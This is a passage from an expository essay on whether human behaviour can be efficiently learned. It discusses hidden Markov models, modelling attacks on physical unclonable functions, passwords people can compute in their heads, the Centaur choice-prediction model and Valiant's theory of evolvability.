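The running parity is hard to find because it doesn't affect any observation until the end. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, show that learning is efficient under a *rank condition*, which requires that no hidden state's distribution of observations, or of next states, is a mixture of other states' distributions. The shopkeeper model satisfies it. Adding a third state with a 55 per cent chance of a warm greeting would violate it, because tossing a coin between "rested" and "tired" gives the same greetings. The states can still be hard to tell apart on any one day, as in the shopkeeper model, where one greeting leaves a lot of doubt.

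Under this condition, a learner only needs to count how often each observation, each pair of consecutive observations and each run of three occurs. The pairs reveal how much the past affects the future, and so how many independent hidden quantities there are. The triples show how each observation x changes those quantities, which the learner records as a table of numbers, Bₓ. The probability of a whole sequence is then a product,

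Pr[x₁, …, xₜ] = cᵀ · Bₓₜ ⋯ Bₓ₂ · Bₓ₁ · b,

where b and c are lists of numbers that the learner also obtains from the counts. The learner never finds out what the hidden states are, only a transformed version that gives the same predictions. If two states print the same things but lead to different successors, the learner can use pairs of observations in place of single ones. The cost rises as the traces get fainter, because the counts must be accurate enough to reveal them.

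Mossel and Roch trace the difficulty to the determinant of the table of transition probabilities, which is 0 when two different mixtures of states lead to exactly the same probabilities for the next state. In the parity process, the determinant is 0 because the next bit is a fresh coin toss and the last bit has no influence on the next state, but the running parity still matters. A process that retained no information from one step to the next would also have a determinant of 0, yet it would be easy to learn. The hard cases are processes that lose some information about the past and keep the rest hidden.

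Mossel and Roch give an efficient learner for models whose determinants are at least one over a polynomial in the length n, and they show that it can't be improved much if parity with noise is hard. Suppose that at each of 100 steps the parity process has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of staying in its current state. This makes the determinants slightly different from 0 but affects only about one sequence in 100 million, so a learner with fewer sequences than that faces essentially the original problem.

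Another approach is to ignore the hidden states and predict from recent observations alone. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) prove in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that this works well on average. Suppose the past carries I bits of information about the future. If a forecaster knows the right probabilities for the next observation given any window of the last ℓ observations, their average surprise is at most I/ℓ bits higher than that of a forecaster who knows the process and its entire past. As with Eve in the previous section, the observation after each bad forecast reveals something about the past, and there are only I bits to reveal.

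For a process that carries 1,000 bits, an average excess of 0.1 bits requires a window of

1,000/0.1 = 10,000 observations,

and the forecast is then typically within about 0.19 of the true distribution. It makes no difference whether the 1,000 bits concern the last minute or the distant past. Learning the probabilities is another matter, because even with yes-or-no observations there are 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ possible windows. Sharan and colleagues show that this exponential growth is unavoidable in general for efficient learners, assuming that parity with noise or certain related problems are hard. A process with 11 bits of memory would need a window of only 110 observations, but this still allows about 10³³ possibilities.

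Average error can also be misleading. In the parity process with a 512-bit string, a forecaster who always says "50 per cent" loses 0.456 bits on the final report and nothing on the other observations. The average loss of 0.0009 bits per observation looks nearly perfect, even though the forecaster has missed the only thing there was to learn. Sharan and colleagues argue that a language model can similarly guess common words well but fail to follow a story's plot, so they suggest giving more weight to the predictions that matter.

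### Noise

Nerve cells are noisy, and noise can make learning harder or easier depending on where it occurs. Noise in the output can make learning harder, as the false reports do in the parity with noise problem.

Noise *inside* the computation tends to destroy the kind of function that hides a key. Suppose a process computes the parity of 256 bits, and each bit has a 1 per cent chance of flipping on the way. The result is right with probability

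½(1 + 0.98²⁵⁶) ≈ 50.3 per cent,

which is useless to anyone, including the process itself. A majority vote over the same number of bits comes out the same about 94 per cent of the time. Majority votes are also easy to learn. In general, when the situations are uniformly random, a function that small random changes seldom affect must be close to a sum of terms that each involve few bits, which is what Servedio's low-degree learner can handle. Sharan and colleagues note that their own hard examples are all of the fragile, parity-like kind, and they hope that someone will prove a similar result for robust sequences.

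Noisy components don't force every function a brain computes to be robust in this way. If they did, noise would be a strong reason to expect learnability. John von Neumann showed in the 1950s how to build reliable computations from unreliable components by running copies in parallel and taking majority votes between stages. With enough redundancy, a noisy network can compute parities or even a pseudorandom function accurately. A brain would therefore need extra redundancy to hide a key despite noise, and whether it has enough depends on how its circuits work.

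Robustness to noise within the brain also differs from robustness to changes in the situation. A redundant network can reliably compute a function that gives an unrelated answer whenever one bit of the input changes.

### Chips that were meant to be unpredictable

A *physical unclonable function* is a chip whose outputs depend on tiny accidental variations in manufacturing that not even the manufacturer can reproduce. Its owner can identify the chip by recording its outputs for some inputs and later checking that the same inputs still produce them. The scheme is secure only if nobody can use known outputs to predict the chip's outputs for new inputs.

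In the *arbiter* design, two electrical signals race through, say, 64 stages. At each stage, one bit of the question decides whether the signals keep to their paths or swap them. The chip outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrives first. The delays vary slightly between stages, and about 65 numbers summarise their effect.

Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, found that these chips are easy to learn. The final gap between the signals is a weighted sum whose weights are the hidden delays, so logistic regression, an ordinary statistical method, can estimate them from answers to random questions. For a chip with 64 stages, 640 examples were enough to predict 95 per cent of answers correctly, which is about how often a real chip gives the same answer when the temperature and voltage vary. With 18,050 examples, accuracy reached 99.9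 per cent after 0.6 seconds of computing. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of stages.

The usual defence, called XORing the chains, is to run several chains of stages side by side on the same input and return the parity of their output bits. The table shows what a consumer computer needed to reach 99 per cent accuracy with 64 stages.

| Chains | Examples | Training time |
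|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,555 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 12,000 | 3 minutes 42 seconds |
| 5 | 80,000 | 2 hours 8 minutes |
| 6 | 200,000 | 31 hours |

The information needed grows slowly with the number of chains, but the search gets much harder. The method often settles on a poor solution and has to start again. Rührmair and colleagues estimate that the number of restarts grows roughly as 65 to the power of the number of chains, divided by a factorial and by the number of examples. The amount of hidden information matters much less than how the chip uses it. Eight chains of 256 stages contain as many hidden delays as one chain of 2,048 stages, but only the single chain is easy to learn.

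These figures came from simulated chips with randomly chosen delays. In a follow-up, *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, the group also used more than four million answers from real chips and found almost the same performance. Becker and Johannes Tobisch later measured how many examples the method needs to reach about the same success rate with different numbers of chains. It needed 12,000 for four chains, 90,000 for five and 750,000 for six. If each additional chain multiplied the number by eight, 16 chains would require nearly 10¹⁵.

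Designers can't add chains freely, because each added chain makes the parity less reliable. If each chain gives a different answer 5 per cent of the time, eight chains together agree with their earlier answer only about 72 per cent of the time. In 2015 Becker used these errors to attack the chips. If a chip gives different answers to the same question, the race in at least one chain must have been close. An attacker who asks every question repeatedly can therefore look for a set of delays that predicts which questions produce close races. This finds one chain at a time, so the difficulty no longer multiplies with each added chain. With 500,000 repeated questions, Becker modelled each of 16 chains with about 99 per cent accuracy. He also made a software copy of a commercial radio tag that used this technology, and the test software accepted it as genuine.

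Majority voting inside the chip can remove the noise, and with it this source of information. But *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (Sayadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) shows that even a perfectly reliable chip reveals its delays. The attack asks the chip a question and then 16 closely related ones, each of which reverses the effect of a single hidden delay. If many of these changes flip the answer, the original race was close, which again gives information about one chain at a time. For a noiseless simulated chip with ten chains, 200,000 such groups of questions led to 93 per cent accuracy on the chip's final answers. The same learning method, given 17 times as many unrelated questions, scored 50.3 per cent, no better than guessing. Sayadi and colleagues also used the attack on a chip they had programmed in hardware.

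The reported accuracies of around 94 per cent for 16 chains are for each chain separately. If the errors were independent, the predicted parity of all 16 would be right only about 56 per cent of the time, so an attacker would have to refine the individual models before using them to impersonate the chip.

The success of the attacks depends heavily on which questions the attacker can ask. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022) describes chips that control access to their answers. No attack known at the time had succeeded against versions with 64 stages and more than nine chains, using the 100 million examples available. Unlike a secure pseudorandom function, these chips need such protection because similar questions lead to similar races between signals.

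### What a limit would have to do

A limit on speed, depth or wiring restricts how much a process can compute. This helps a learner little, because even a shallow network can compute a keyed function. A limit on memory restricts what the process can carry from one moment to the next, but the key can be stored in its fixed structure. The learnable cases in this section are learnable because their hidden state shows in the output. The shopkeeper's fatigue changes the greetings a little every day, and slightly changing a chip's input reveals how close the race was.

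A brain might be like this. If a person gave a different answer when asked the same question again, or a slightly different one, that would suggest they had been close to undecided. If every hidden quantity that affects later behaviour also had small, separate effects on behaviour now, a learner might be able to find these quantities one by one, as Becker did with the chains.

Being small, slow and noisy doesn't guarantee such traces, however. Rührmair and colleagues note that a designer can defeat their attacks by correcting the errors in a chip's answers and passing the result through a one-way function before releasing it. This takes only a small extra circuit and leaves the chip's delays unchanged, but the learner no longer sees anything that varies smoothly with those delays. Anyone arguing on physical grounds that people are learnable would have to explain why nothing in a brain does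 what that extra circuit does.

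## What people can compute in their heads and how predictable they are

People can follow some instructions that make their answers hard to predict. Cryptographers have designed a few such schemes for people such as a traveller who has lost their luggage and must prove their identity from memory while an eavesdropper records every answer. If these schemes are secure, a human brain can produce hard-to-learn output after a few hours of practice. This would not tell us how much ordinary behaviour is also hard to learn.

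### Answering with deliberate mistakes

*Secure Human Identification Protocols* (Hopper and Blum, 2001) bases a login method on parity with noise. The person and the computer share a secret set of positions. In each round, the computer sends a random string of bits and the person reports the parity of the bits in those positions, occasionally giving the wrong answer on purpose.

A version for people uses decimal digits and a short secret. The person adds the digits in the secret positions and reports the last digit of the total. Suppose the secret positions are 2, 5 and 9, and the computer sends

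4 7 1 0 8 3 9 2 6 5 5 1.

The digits in those positions are 7, 8 and 6, which add up to 21, so the answer is 1. When the person has decided to make a mistake, they report some other digit.

The computer can tolerate the mistakes because it asks many questions. If the odd-or-even version has 40 rounds, the user makes a mistake one time in eight, and the computer accepts anyone with at least 32 correct answers, the real user gets in about 94 per cent of the time. Someone who guesses gets in about once in 11,000 attempts, close to the 1 in 10,000 that Hopper and Blum give for a cash machine.

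The protocol is provably secure against eavesdroppers who want to answer in the person's place if parity with noise is hard, as Katz and Shin note in *Parallel and Concurrent Security of the HB and HB+ Protocols*. It isn't secure against an attacker who can pose as the computer. The attacker could send the same string, with a single 1 in it, 21 times and take the majority answer, which almost certainly reveals whether the position of the 1 is in the secret.

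The limits of human memory also weaken the scheme. If the computer sends 200 digits and the secret is a set of 12 positions, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible secrets. But Hopper and Blum's best attack only has to list the possible halves of the secret, six positions each, and find two that together give the right answers. There are about 80 billion halves, which one well-equipped computer could handle. *A New Human Identification Protocol and Coppersmith's Baby-Step Giant-Step Algorithm* (Asghar, Pieprzyk and Wang, 2010) describes a general attack that further lowers the security of some of the leading schemes.

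A longer secret would resist these attacks, but it would take longer to use. Hopper and Blum already consider their protocols close to the limit of what people can do. They estimate that about one person in ten could, four times out of five, log in within five minutes and without errors. They call the protocols impractical and present them as evidence that better ones are possible.

They also propose a function that needs no deliberate mistakes. The secret is a list of pairs of positions, and the person adds up the smaller digit from each pair and answers with the last digit of the sum. With the pairs (2, 5) and (9, 11), the digits above give 7 and 5, which add up to 12, so the answer is 2. Taking the smaller digit means that the answers are no longer simple sums of the digits. An eavesdropper can get around this by treating every possible pair as a separate unknown, but 200 positions make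 19,900 pairs, so solving the equations takes about 19,900 answers. With only a few answers per login, someone who logs in daily would take many years to produce that many.

### A memorised table of digits

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Human Computable Passwords*, tried to make the mental work bearable. The user memorises a random digit for each of 100 pictures, which took Jeremiah Blocki about two hours. To get one digit of a password, the user looks at a row of 14 of these pictures, numbered 0 to 13. The row is public, so an eavesdropper can see it too. The user then does the following:

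1. Recall the digits for pictures 10 and 11, add them, and keep the last digit of the sum.
2. Find the picture with that number and recall its digit.
3. Add the digits for pictures 12 and 13, and keep the last digit of the total.

Suppose pictures 10 and 11 have the digits 7 and 6. These add up to 13, which ends in 3, so the user looks at picture 3. If its digit is 5, and pictures 12 and 13 have the digits 5 and 8, the three digits add up to 18 and the answer is 8. This takes nine mental operations: five recalls, three additions and one search. The user keeps at most three things in mind at a time. With practice, Blocki took 7.5 seconds, so a ten-digit password would take him a little over a minute.

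The secret is 100 digits long, so an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could work it out from about 100 answers, or ten passwords. Blocki and colleagues conjecture that an efficient eavesdropper needs around n^1.5 answers, where n is the number of pictures. For 100 pictures, that is 1,000 answers, or 100 passwords. In a variant where one digit picks the picture and three digits go into the sum, the figure rises to n², or 10,000 answers, though the user still needs only nine operations.

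The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Blocki and colleagues prove the bound for statistical query learners, which only estimate averages. The main method outside that class is elimination, in which the eavesdropper guesses the digits of two particular pictures and keeps only the rows where those two appear in places 10 and 11. If the guess is right, the eavesdropper knows which picture the user looked up in each of these rows, so every answer is a plain sum. Only about one row in 10,000 qualifies and the eavesdropper needs about 100, so this attack takes around a million answers.

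Blocki and colleagues also ran a general-purpose solver on 10,000 answers for two and a half days on a desktop computer, and it failed to find the table. They published challenges with a prize of $20 each, which were still unsolved when they revised the paper in 2016. These are weak tests by the standards of professional code-breaking. The theoretical bounds describe what happens as the number of pictures grows, so they guarantee nothing about 100 pictures.

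Blocki and colleagues prove that anyone who can predict the scheme's answers better than by guessing can reconstruct a table that resembles the real one. If the conjecture is true, an efficient learner that has seen too few answers will get only about 10 per cent of new rows right.

With a million answers, a learner can predict new ones. A million is n³ for n = 100, and n³ is a polynomial, so the scheme counts as efficiently learnable under the definition in the first section, unlike a pseudorandom function, which stays unpredictable after any polynomial number of examples. In practice, the user is protected because people are slow. At 7.5 seconds each, a million answers would take 87 days without a break.

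### How many steps fit in a head

The usual distinction between polynomial and exponential growth seems to be the wrong one for mental work. *The complexity of human computation via a concrete model* (Blum and Vempala, 2020) makes this case by comparing the exponential function 10^(x/10) with the linear function 10(x + 10). The exponential function is smaller for the values of x that a person could handle in their head, up to about 25. The paper therefore counts exact steps.

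Their model treats a person as a small computer with a large long-term memory that is quick to read but slow to write, and a short-term memory that holds two or three items. Recalling a memorised digit takes one step, as does moving attention to the next letter of a word. Adding 4 and 3 takes one step, while adding 4 and 9 and dropping the 1 from 13 takes two. A password scheme counts as humanly usable if people can learn its rules in ten minutes, memorise a key within two hours, including rehearsals, and then work out a password within a minute. One of the schemes in *The Complexity of Human Computation* (2017), an earlier version of the work, takes 5n − 2 steps for a website name of n letters, or 38 steps for an eight-letter name.

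People can learn to compute passwords in their heads. In *Usability of Humanly Computable Passwords* (Samadi, Vempala and Kalai, 2017), participants learned a scheme and rehearsed it on a few websites. In follow-up tests, the trained participants could work out an eight-character password for a new website in under 20 seconds.

Blum and Vempala measure security by a number Q. An observer who has seen fewer than Q passwords has less than a one in ten chance of guessing the next one. Someone who uses the same password everywhere has a Q of 1, because seeing one password reveals all the others. This measure doesn't assume that any problem is computationally hard, and it holds even if the observer has unlimited computing power. However, Q has to be small, because a memorised key contains little information. Blocki and colleagues say that earlier schemes of this type leave some uncertainty after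 an observer has seen about three passwords.

A second set of proposals relies on hard problems. Blum and Vempala offer a candidate for a one-way function that people can compute in their heads. They require that inverting it take at least 10²⁴ steps, or about eight weeks on the fastest supercomputer of 2018. They also offer a candidate generator that turns n random digits into 2n digits that look random to any computer limited to 10¹² steps. The seed length n has to be at least 20, because a computer could run through all ten billion 10-digit seeds. In the 2017 version, they acknowledge that the security of such a candidate is only a hope.

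Even if these candidates are secure, they don't let people carry out every standard cryptographic construction in their heads. The tree construction of Goldreich and colleagues builds a pseudorandom function from a generator by feeding each output back in as the next seed. Blum and Vempala point out that people may be able to compute two functions but not one after the other, because the result of the first may not fit in short-term memory. Someone working without paper therefore can't easily use the tree construction with a mental generator. Blocki's scheme avoids chaining by keeping all its secret material in long-term memory.

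### Does this kind of behaviour count?

A defender of the AI-by-Learning theorem could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones, so some human behaviour must be unlearnable. Guerzhoy anticipates this defence and gives several replies.

Guerzhoy doubts that people can execute *arbitrary* algorithms in their minds, because working memory is so limited. Anything long would need pen and paper. Including the written steps in the data may make the learning problem easier, and leaving them out may make it unnatural. His example is a one-time pad, a cipher that adds a fresh random key to each message. Nobody can learn to predict a person's coded messages if the pad is secret and the data omit it. He doesn't find this interesting, because someone who can choose the data adversarially can always find a part that nobody can learn.

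He adds that the algorithms people carry out are probably known ones, or close to them. If the data include program code for those algorithms, the learning problem is very likely tractable. This reply works for long division, where code can teach a learner the procedure, but not for the password schemes, because their rules are already public and the code doesn't contain anyone's private key. The eavesdropper on Blocki can read the three steps in the published paper but still doesn't know the 100 digits.

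The complaint about selecting the data is stronger, though its force depends on what is being claimed. One keyed scheme that a person can carry out is enough to refute the claim that *everything* a brain can do is efficiently learnable. But it provides very little evidence about whether behavior is learnable in the situations people usually meet, and a theorem about human-like systems needs a result about those situations.

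Predicting what people have written can take far more computing power than writing it did, even when nobody has selected the text adversarially. People who discuss language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text, often mention *hashes*. A hash is a short fingerprint that a public program computes from a text. Someone can easily compute a text's hash and post it followed by the text, but a reader who has seen only the hash can't feasibly predict the text unless it is easy to guess. Lists of large numbers followed by their prime factors are similarly easy to write and hard to predict.

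Such a hash nevertheless adds little to a forecaster's surprise. When a 256-bit hash comes before its text, a forecaster with unlimited computing power could use the hash to rule out nearly all candidate texts. An efficient forecaster predicts the text as though the hash weren't there, so its surprise is up to 256 bits higher. If the text comes first, even an efficient forecaster can compute the hash, provided that it knows the program and has time to run it. An imitator can produce either order by making up a text and then computing its hash, just as the process that printed one-way permutation pairs chose the answer first. We can also learn little about brains from these hard pairs, since computers calculated the hashes.

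### What a small hard part costs

Suppose a fraction p of the situations people meet call for a yes-or-no answer that depends on a hidden key. An imitator without the key guesses in those situations and is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is p/2 lower than that of someone with the key. If p is 0.1 per cent, the difference is 0.05 percentage points.

The table works this out for an imitator that is right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary yes-or-no situations.

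| Share of keyed situations | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy when guessing | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80.02% | 79.97% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 80.2% | 79.7% | 0.5 |
| 10% | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| 90% | 98% | 53% | 45 |

A loss of 0.05 percentage points in accuracy is hard to detect. When accuracy is near 80 per cent, a test needs about 2.5 million randomly chosen situations for that loss to reach two standard errors.

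Whether the imitator has failed depends on the standard. Under Premise 3, any fixed loss counts as failure, however small, so even one keyed situation in a thousand makes behaviour unlearnable in the strict sense. But an engineer who wants to come within 5 points could tolerate 10 per cent of situations being keyed.

In the AI-by-Learning theorem, a model succeeds if it predicts better than chance. The last row of the table meets that standard, since 53 per cent is better than 50. A hard part of human behaviour can therefore support the theorem's conclusion about people only if it covers practically all of what they do. That is unlikely, because behaviour has ordinary structure. As Guerzhoy notes, a model of human chess moves would have to respect the rules of chess. Suppose a person in some position might play any of 5 moves. There are 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a different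 finishing square, so blind guessing succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. A program that uses only the rules and picks at random among 30 legal moves succeeds 17 per cent of the time, far better than chance, without having learned anything about people.

### Trying to be unpredictable

People are fairly easy to predict even when they try not to be. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that tried to guess which of two options a person chose. It won a little over 53 per cent of nearly 10,000 plays, which would almost never happen by luck. Claude Shannon then built a simpler machine. It recorded whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether they had switched in between, which gives eight possible situations. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine guessed that they would do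 it again. Otherwise it guessed at random.

Psychologists have since found the same weakness in people who try to make up a random sequence of coin tosses. These people switch between heads and tails on about 60 per cent of tosses rather than half, so a predictor that always bets on a switch is right 60 per cent of the time. But each toss still has 0.97 bits of entropy out of a possible 1, so this habit makes the sequence only slightly predictable.

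Training can also change this habit. Allen Neuringer, a psychologist, reported in 1986 that people who received feedback from statistical tests learned to produce sequences that passed them. A person with a memorised key and a good pseudorandom generator they can run in their head could presumably do better still. The sequence studies therefore show what people do without a method and don't establish a limit on what a brain can produce. They still matter for Hopper and Blum's login, which relies on people to make their deliberate mistakes at random. If someone makes a mistake on every eighth question, an eavesdropper can discard those rounds and use the rest to solve for the secret by Gaussian elimination.

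### Predicting choices in the laboratory

The broadest attempt to predict ordinary human choices is Centaur, which Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025. They took a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta and trained it further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with tasks such as gambling and memory games. The transcripts covered more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. To test the model, they held back a tenth of the participants and had it predict each choice from the task and that person's earlier choices.

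Centaur's average surprise per choice, using natural logarithms, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the language model without the extra training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for the individual experiments. A score of 0.44 means that the model gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent, on a geometric average, and a score of 0.56 means about 57 per cent.

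Critics mostly accept Centaur's scores but dispute what they mean. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues got Centaur to recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven, which suggests that the model doesn't share the limits that shape human answers. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the same letter. In some tasks Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices well, so it was probably relying more on patterns in the sequence of choices than on an understanding of the question. Sabrina Namazova, Sebastian Musslick and colleagues had the model act as a participant instead of predicting one, and its behaviour differed systematically from people's.

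Namazova's result is an example of the gap between predicting a person's choices and imitating them. A predictor is given the person's real earlier choices at every step, but an imitator has to continue from its own, so its small errors can build up.

Centaur is good evidence that human choices in these tasks contain a lot of regularity that an efficient learner can find, but it can't rule out that some behaviour depends on a secret key. A forecaster without the key would have an expected log loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, on a yes-or-no answer that depends on it, where the loss could have been 0. If one choice in a thousand were like this, the average loss would rise by about 0.0007, and Centaur's lead over the specialised models is about 170 times as large. The 160 experiments also used tasks that psychologists designed to reveal regularities, and none required participants to compute a password.

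The remaining surprise of 0.44 could also have several sources. Some of it must be genuine variation, as when someone would choose differently on another day. Some could come from causes that a better model would find. In principle, some could come from pseudorandom answers computed from a secret key, which by definition no efficient test on fresh situations can tell from coin tosses.

Asking the same question twice partly distinguishes a fixed key from a coin toss, because a key gives the same answer each time and a coin may not. Suppose people who face the same two options again, with no memory of their earlier choice, repeat it 74.5 per cent of the time. If they are equally consistent in every situation, each person chooses one option with a probability of 85 per cent, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. A perfect predictor would then be right 85 per cent of the time. If the best model reached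 only 65 per cent and stayed there as the data and computing power grew, the 20-point gap might come from something like a key, or from ordinary causes that the transcripts leave out, such as what each participant had experienced before entering the laboratory.

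## What evolution would have to guarantee

Experiments on choices can give at most a hint of a hidden key. Another approach is to ask whether anything could have put a key into human brains. Mutation and natural selection built those brains by trial and error, using a limited number of organisms. If trial and error can produce only behaviour that one efficient learner can master, then human behaviour is efficiently learnable, at least where selection shaped it.

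### Valiant's model of selection

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats evolution as a restricted form of learning. An organism senses n conditions, each present or absent, and has two possible responses, written +1 and −1. For every combination x of conditions, one response is better for the organism. These better responses make up the *ideal function* f. The organism's genome encodes some function r of its own, and its *performance* is

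Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x),

where the sum runs over all combinations and D(x) is how often x occurs. The organism gains a point each time it responds in the ideal way and loses one each time it doesn't, and its performance is the average. An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that responds by coin toss scores 0.

Each generation has three steps:

1. The current genome produces a polynomial number of mutants.
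2. Each mutant has a polynomial number of experiences and receives its average score.
3. If some mutants beat the current genome by at least a set tolerance, one of them takes over. If none does, a mutant with about the same score takes over, or the genome stays as it is.

A class of ideal functions is *evolvable* if, for every function in the class and every starting genome, this process reaches a performance above 1 − ε, with probability above 1 − ε, in polynomially many generations. Mutation can be any efficient random procedure, but only the total scores influence which mutant takes over. Valiant imposes this restriction because the link between genes and behaviour may be too complicated for mutations to target particular failures.

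Take a cell that should make a certain protein only when proteins 1 and 4 are both present. It can sense four proteins, each present half the time independently of the others. A mutation can add a protein to the cell's rule, drop one, or swap one for another. Suppose the cell starts with the rule "make it if protein 2 is present". This rule has seven mutants, and five of them score higher. Here is one path that selection could take:

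| Proteins the rule requires | Agreement with the ideal | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 75% | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 1 and 4 | 100% | 1 |

Even the mutant that requires proteins 2 and 3 scores 0.25, better than the starting rule, because it makes the protein less often and so is wrong less often. Valiant proves that such detours do not stop evolution from finding the right rule. With n proteins there are 2ⁿ possible rules of this kind, but about n² mutants per generation and on the order of n log(n/ε) generations are enough. The proof also covers rules of the form "any of these proteins", but in both cases it assumes that the conditions are independent and equally likely to be present or absent.

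### What a score can reveal

In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved that a class is evolvable exactly when it is learnable from *correlation queries*, in which the learner proposes a function g and receives the average of f(x)g(x), with a small error, where f is the target function. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the theorem. Evolvability immediately implies learnability from these queries, because a mutant's score is the answer to a query about that mutant. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains that the proof of the converse builds an evolutionary algorithm that simulates the queries.

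Roughly, the genome stores the answers to the learner's earlier queries. One mutation mixes a little of g into the organism's behaviour and adds "yes" to the record. If g correlates well enough with the ideal function, this mutant scores higher and takes over. Otherwise, a mutant that only adds "no" takes over as a neutral change. Eventually the record holds every answer the learner would have received, and the genome can compute what the learner would have concluded.

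Correlation queries are a restricted kind of statistical query, so they cannot learn parities efficiently. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs. A mutant that computes the parity of 50 of the 51 conditions in the ideal function therefore scores 0, the same as a coin toss, even though it is missing only one condition.

More elaborate mutants hardly help. The squares of any function's correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most a million parities can have a correlation of 0.001 or more with any one mutant. Testing a trillion mutants would therefore produce a detectable signal for at most 10¹⁸ parities. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ parities, so that is about one in a trillion.

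Parities are not evolvable, but Gaussian elimination can learn them from noiseless data, so evolvability is stricter than learnability. Valiant concedes that parities may look biologically unnatural, and replies that his theory predicts this.

The model may exclude too much. *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability* (Kanade, 2011) cites Feldman's proof that even simple weighted votes are not evolvable if selection has to work under every possible distribution of conditions. But *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) presents a large new family of evolution algorithms and concludes that evolvability is more versatile than there was reason to suspect.

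Pseudorandom functions fall outside the evolvable classes for a stronger reason, which is that they are not efficiently learnable. Every evolvable class is efficiently learnable, because a learner can run Valiant's process by using labelled examples to compute the scores.

### Replaying evolution

This suggests an argument that human behaviour is learnable. An imitator collects situations and people's responses to them. It starts with any program, generates mutants, scores each by how often it agrees with the people, and switches to a better one. If people respond ideally, the imitator's scores match those that selection acted on, apart from sampling error. The search should therefore succeed in polynomially many steps.

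The argument replaces premise 3 with the assumption that human behaviour belongs to an evolvable class, and the rest follows from Valiant's proof. But this assumption is much stronger than the claim that natural selection produced us.

Evolution would first have to guarantee that people do what selection favoured. But people drive cars and play chess, and selection has had almost no time to favour any way of doing either. *More Thumbs Than Rules* raises a similar doubt about simple rules of thumb, which may have evolved for one purpose and been co-opted for another. Random lapses would do little harm, because if people give the wrong response one time in ten, every score shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 and the imitator only needs more examples.

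Systematic departures are worse, because selection in the model depends on tiny differences. The tolerance in Valiant's algorithm for the protein rules is 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 100 conditions, a target of ε = 0.1 and a constant in the proof set to 1. A consistent departure in one situation in a million could in principle move the search in the wrong direction.

The imitator must also see the situations in which selection acted, because a search that works for one distribution of situations may get stuck on another. Valiant notes that evolution can be set back when the frequencies of situations change, although improvement then resumes under the new conditions. An imitator today has records of modern life, which mostly leave out the smells, hunger and tones of voice that people were responding to.

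Valiant's own account of how complex organisms arise poses a further difficulty. He proposes that evolution happens in stages, each with its own ideal function and each building on the results of earlier ones. Arbitrarily complex circuits can evolve this way as long as each addition is useful in itself, but an imitator sees only the final behaviour.

A behaviour can be easy to evolve through a series of targets but hard to learn from the last one. Suppose an organism can sense 512 conditions, and its environment first rewards it for responding to condition 7, then for computing the parity of conditions 7 and 30, then the parity of 7, 30 and 112, and so on. At each stage there are at most 512 possible additions to test. After 256 stages the organism computes the parity of 256 conditions. If it also gives the wrong response one time in eight, an imitator that sees only the final behaviour has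 to learn parity with noise. Nobody has found environments that change in this kind of order.

A polynomial bound can also be too large to be reassuring. Valiant's proof uses about (n/ε)⁶ experiences per mutant, which is 10¹⁸ for n = 100 conditions and ε = 0.1. That many are enough for the proof, but nature may need far fewer. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm*, say that the framework remains largely untested empirically.

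A literal replay would take a huge amount of computation. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived. If each lived for 30 years and made one response a second, they made about 10²⁰ responses. If simulating one response takes 10¹⁵ steps, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about three billion years to replay them, without counting any earlier animals. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes evolution as a slow, inefficient algorithm that succeeded because it worked on huge numbers of individuals in parallel over hundreds of millions of years. The imitator can instead study individual examples, which selection in Valiant's model cannot do, and may learn much faster, but the guarantee comes from the replay.

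Finally, selection may have favoured a program for learning rather than particular responses. The ideal function would then take as input a person's whole past and present situation. An imitator without that past would lack part of the input, and one with a full record would have to search with a far larger n.

### Whether selection would get there at all

The replay argument also assumes that selection reliably reaches good behaviour. Several results by van Rooij's group cast doubt on this. Psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer hold that the mind contains an *adaptive toolbox* of simple rules, such as "bet on the player you have heard of", and a rule for choosing among them. The theory is attractive because the rules are easy to use, but Otworowska and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding a good toolbox is NP-hard.

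*Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2019) restates and extends that theorem. An environment consists of situations, the events that occur in each, and the actions that would be satisfactory there. A toolbox picks an action by checking a limited number of events, and its quality is the share of situations in which it picks a satisfactory action. For an environment with 40 events and 10 actions, there are about 6 × 10⁸⁶ toolboxes, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. Some huge collections are easy to search, but according to the theorem, no efficient procedure always finds a toolbox that meets a set quality standard, however low, unless P = NP.

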